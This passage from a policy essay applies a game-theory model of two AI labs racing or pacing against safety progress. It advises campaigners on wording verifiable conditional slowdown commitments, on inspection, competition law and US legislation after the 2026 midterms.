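In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can react as they go, choosing at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to a maximum speed of 1. Safety advances by itself at a speed *g* between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability advances and shrink at a rate *β* as its rival's does.

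Pacing means that both firms advance only as fast as safety does. Whether they can keep this up depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the average danger they would face if both raced:

- If it is below *(1 − g)(α − β)*, they race, because even together they would earn more by racing.
- If it is between that and *(1 − g)α*, they might race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.
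- If it is above *(1 − g)α*, pacing can last and permanent racing can't, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and safety advancing at half of top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 0.9 of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth while they wait for safety to catch up.

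In the middle case, which is the most useful for campaigners, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, earns 1.5% less than if it had raced all along. If the rival joins it in pacing, the leader does better. The firms can sustain pacing if each promises to hold back as long as the other does, and to race for good otherwise. A campaign that persuaded both labs to expect restraint from each other might therefore succeed without threatening either with a large loss.

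Hidden progress weakens this arrangement. If a firm can develop a model in secret for *L* months and breaks the agreement on the first day, it builds a lead of *L × (1 − g)* before its rival can respond, and that lead lasts. If the safe pace is half of top speed (*g* = 0.5), six months of secrecy gives it a lead of three months' progress at top speed. In the middle case, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives only if the delay in discovery is short enough. Under their formula, that limit rises with the danger. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, raising a constant hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the limit about seven times as long.

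They conclude that firms can benefit from letting outsiders, such as METR's embedded evaluators, see their internal progress. This access shortens the delay only if the rival firm learns what the evaluators find.

The model has only two firms, and both care only about profit. A third lab that refused to take part could spoil the agreement, as could a leader who believed that the other firm must never win. But firms that cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

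### How to word a conditional demand

A conditional demand asks a lab to slow down if its rivals do. The lab gives up much less than it would under unconditional restraint, but a badly worded condition can let it do nothing indefinitely. If two labs each promise to slow down as soon as the other does, both can keep their promises for years without slowing down.

Campaigners can avoid the deadlock by asking for restraint that starts immediately and lapses if nobody joins in. For example, they could ask Anthropic to promise the following:

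> From 1 March 2027, we will wait 60 days after training each frontier model before using it for capability research. If OpenAI and Google have not adopted the same wait by 1 June, we will return to 14 days. An evaluator with access to all three companies will decide whether OpenAI and Google have done so and publish the decision.

If the rivals refuse, Anthropic will probably have waited 60 days for only one model. Lifland estimates a delay of two months over the whole takeoff, or about ten days for each of six generations of models. At the middle stake, ten days would cost roughly $14 billion and two months would cost $83 billion, so the limited promise is still expensive but much easier to accept.

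Rosenbacke and colleagues want any commitment of this kind to include a named person who answers for it, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. They also ask whether the decision would hold if competitors continued. A lab that makes a conditional promise openly says it would not, so the promise's value depends on how the lab defines the condition.

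| Part of the promise | Wording that lets the lab do nothing | Wording that is harder to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | "All competitors" | Two named rivals |
| Who moves first | "Once others have begun" | The lab starts now and may stop on a fixed date |
| Who decides | The lab, on "clear evidence" | An outside evaluator with access to each lab |
| What they must do | "Comparable measures" | The same number of days |
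| Which models count | "Highly capable" models | Every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power |

Anthropic's Appendix A has not yet required the company to wait, partly because it uses several of the phrases in the middle column. A lab might also make its promise depend on a partner that will never agree. A promise to slow down once every lab in China does commits the lab to very little, even if the fear behind it is sincere. Campaigners can ask the lab to commit first to a smaller step that depends only on American rivals.

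Outsiders also have to be able to check that a lab has met the demand. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists what an inspector would need to see to enforce different rules. To enforce a wait before using a new model, the inspector needs to know which model the lab's capability researchers are using. To enforce a minimum share of computing power for safety, the inspector has to decide which work counts as safety research. A cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe is harder still to enforce, because someone has to estimate the risk. The wait is probably the best rule to start with.

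Competition law may hinder an agreement among labs to wait, because rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Gan notes in a paper on racing that the US Justice Department judges joint work on standards by its overall effects, and distinguishes safety and pacing standards from agreements on prices or output. That doesn't guarantee approval, so a campaign should ask each lab to support a law that permits or requires the wait. A requirement would also bind rivals who refuse to join.

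### From reputation to legislation

Damage to a lab's reputation can lead to a law even if the lab never gives in. Legislators don't have to compensate a company for its place in the race, and a rule that binds every lab leaves that place mostly unchanged. A campaign doesn't have to raise the law's chance of passing by much to be useful. In Gan's model, delaying one of three labs by a week removes about as much hazard as delaying all three by a third of a week. If a law would delay every lab by 60 days, a campaign that raised its chance of passing by about four percentage points would remove as much hazard, on average, as one that delayed a single lab by a week.

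Break-ins by AI agents had prompted members of Congress to consider legislation before the 2026 midterms. In August, members were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

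After the election, Democratic committee chairs will decide which bills get a vote, and any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends in January, including the FRONTIER Act, will have to start again. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. The industry's election funds did poorly and the funds that favour safety rules did well, so candidates have less reason to fear the industry's money. A subpoena can also make a lab hand over documents that no boycott could obtain, and their contents may strengthen the case for a law.

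Yet the election wasn't a vote for slowing down AI. Candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and Transformer found little sign that AI decided many votes outside some local contests and ballot measures. Congress could answer those worries with laws on data centres and chatbots that don't affect the race between labs. President Trump, who opposed a coordinated slowdown in September, could also veto a bill to slow AI down, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

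A lab's poor reputation can even help it get a weak law, if legislators want to be seen to act and the industry offers them a draft. Campaigners who seek a law need to say which clauses matter before the bargaining begins. The most important are a limit that applies to every frontier lab, inspectors who can report what they find to the government, and no rule that cancels stronger state laws.

Evidence is likely to be more useful to legislators than outrage. A legislator can use a record of broken promises, late incident reports and secret training runs to work out what a law has to forbid, but can't do much with four million signatures against ChatGPT. Campaigners should also ask each lab to support a specific bill in public. That takes no research time, and a lab that says it would slow down if its rivals had to as well would find it awkward to refuse.
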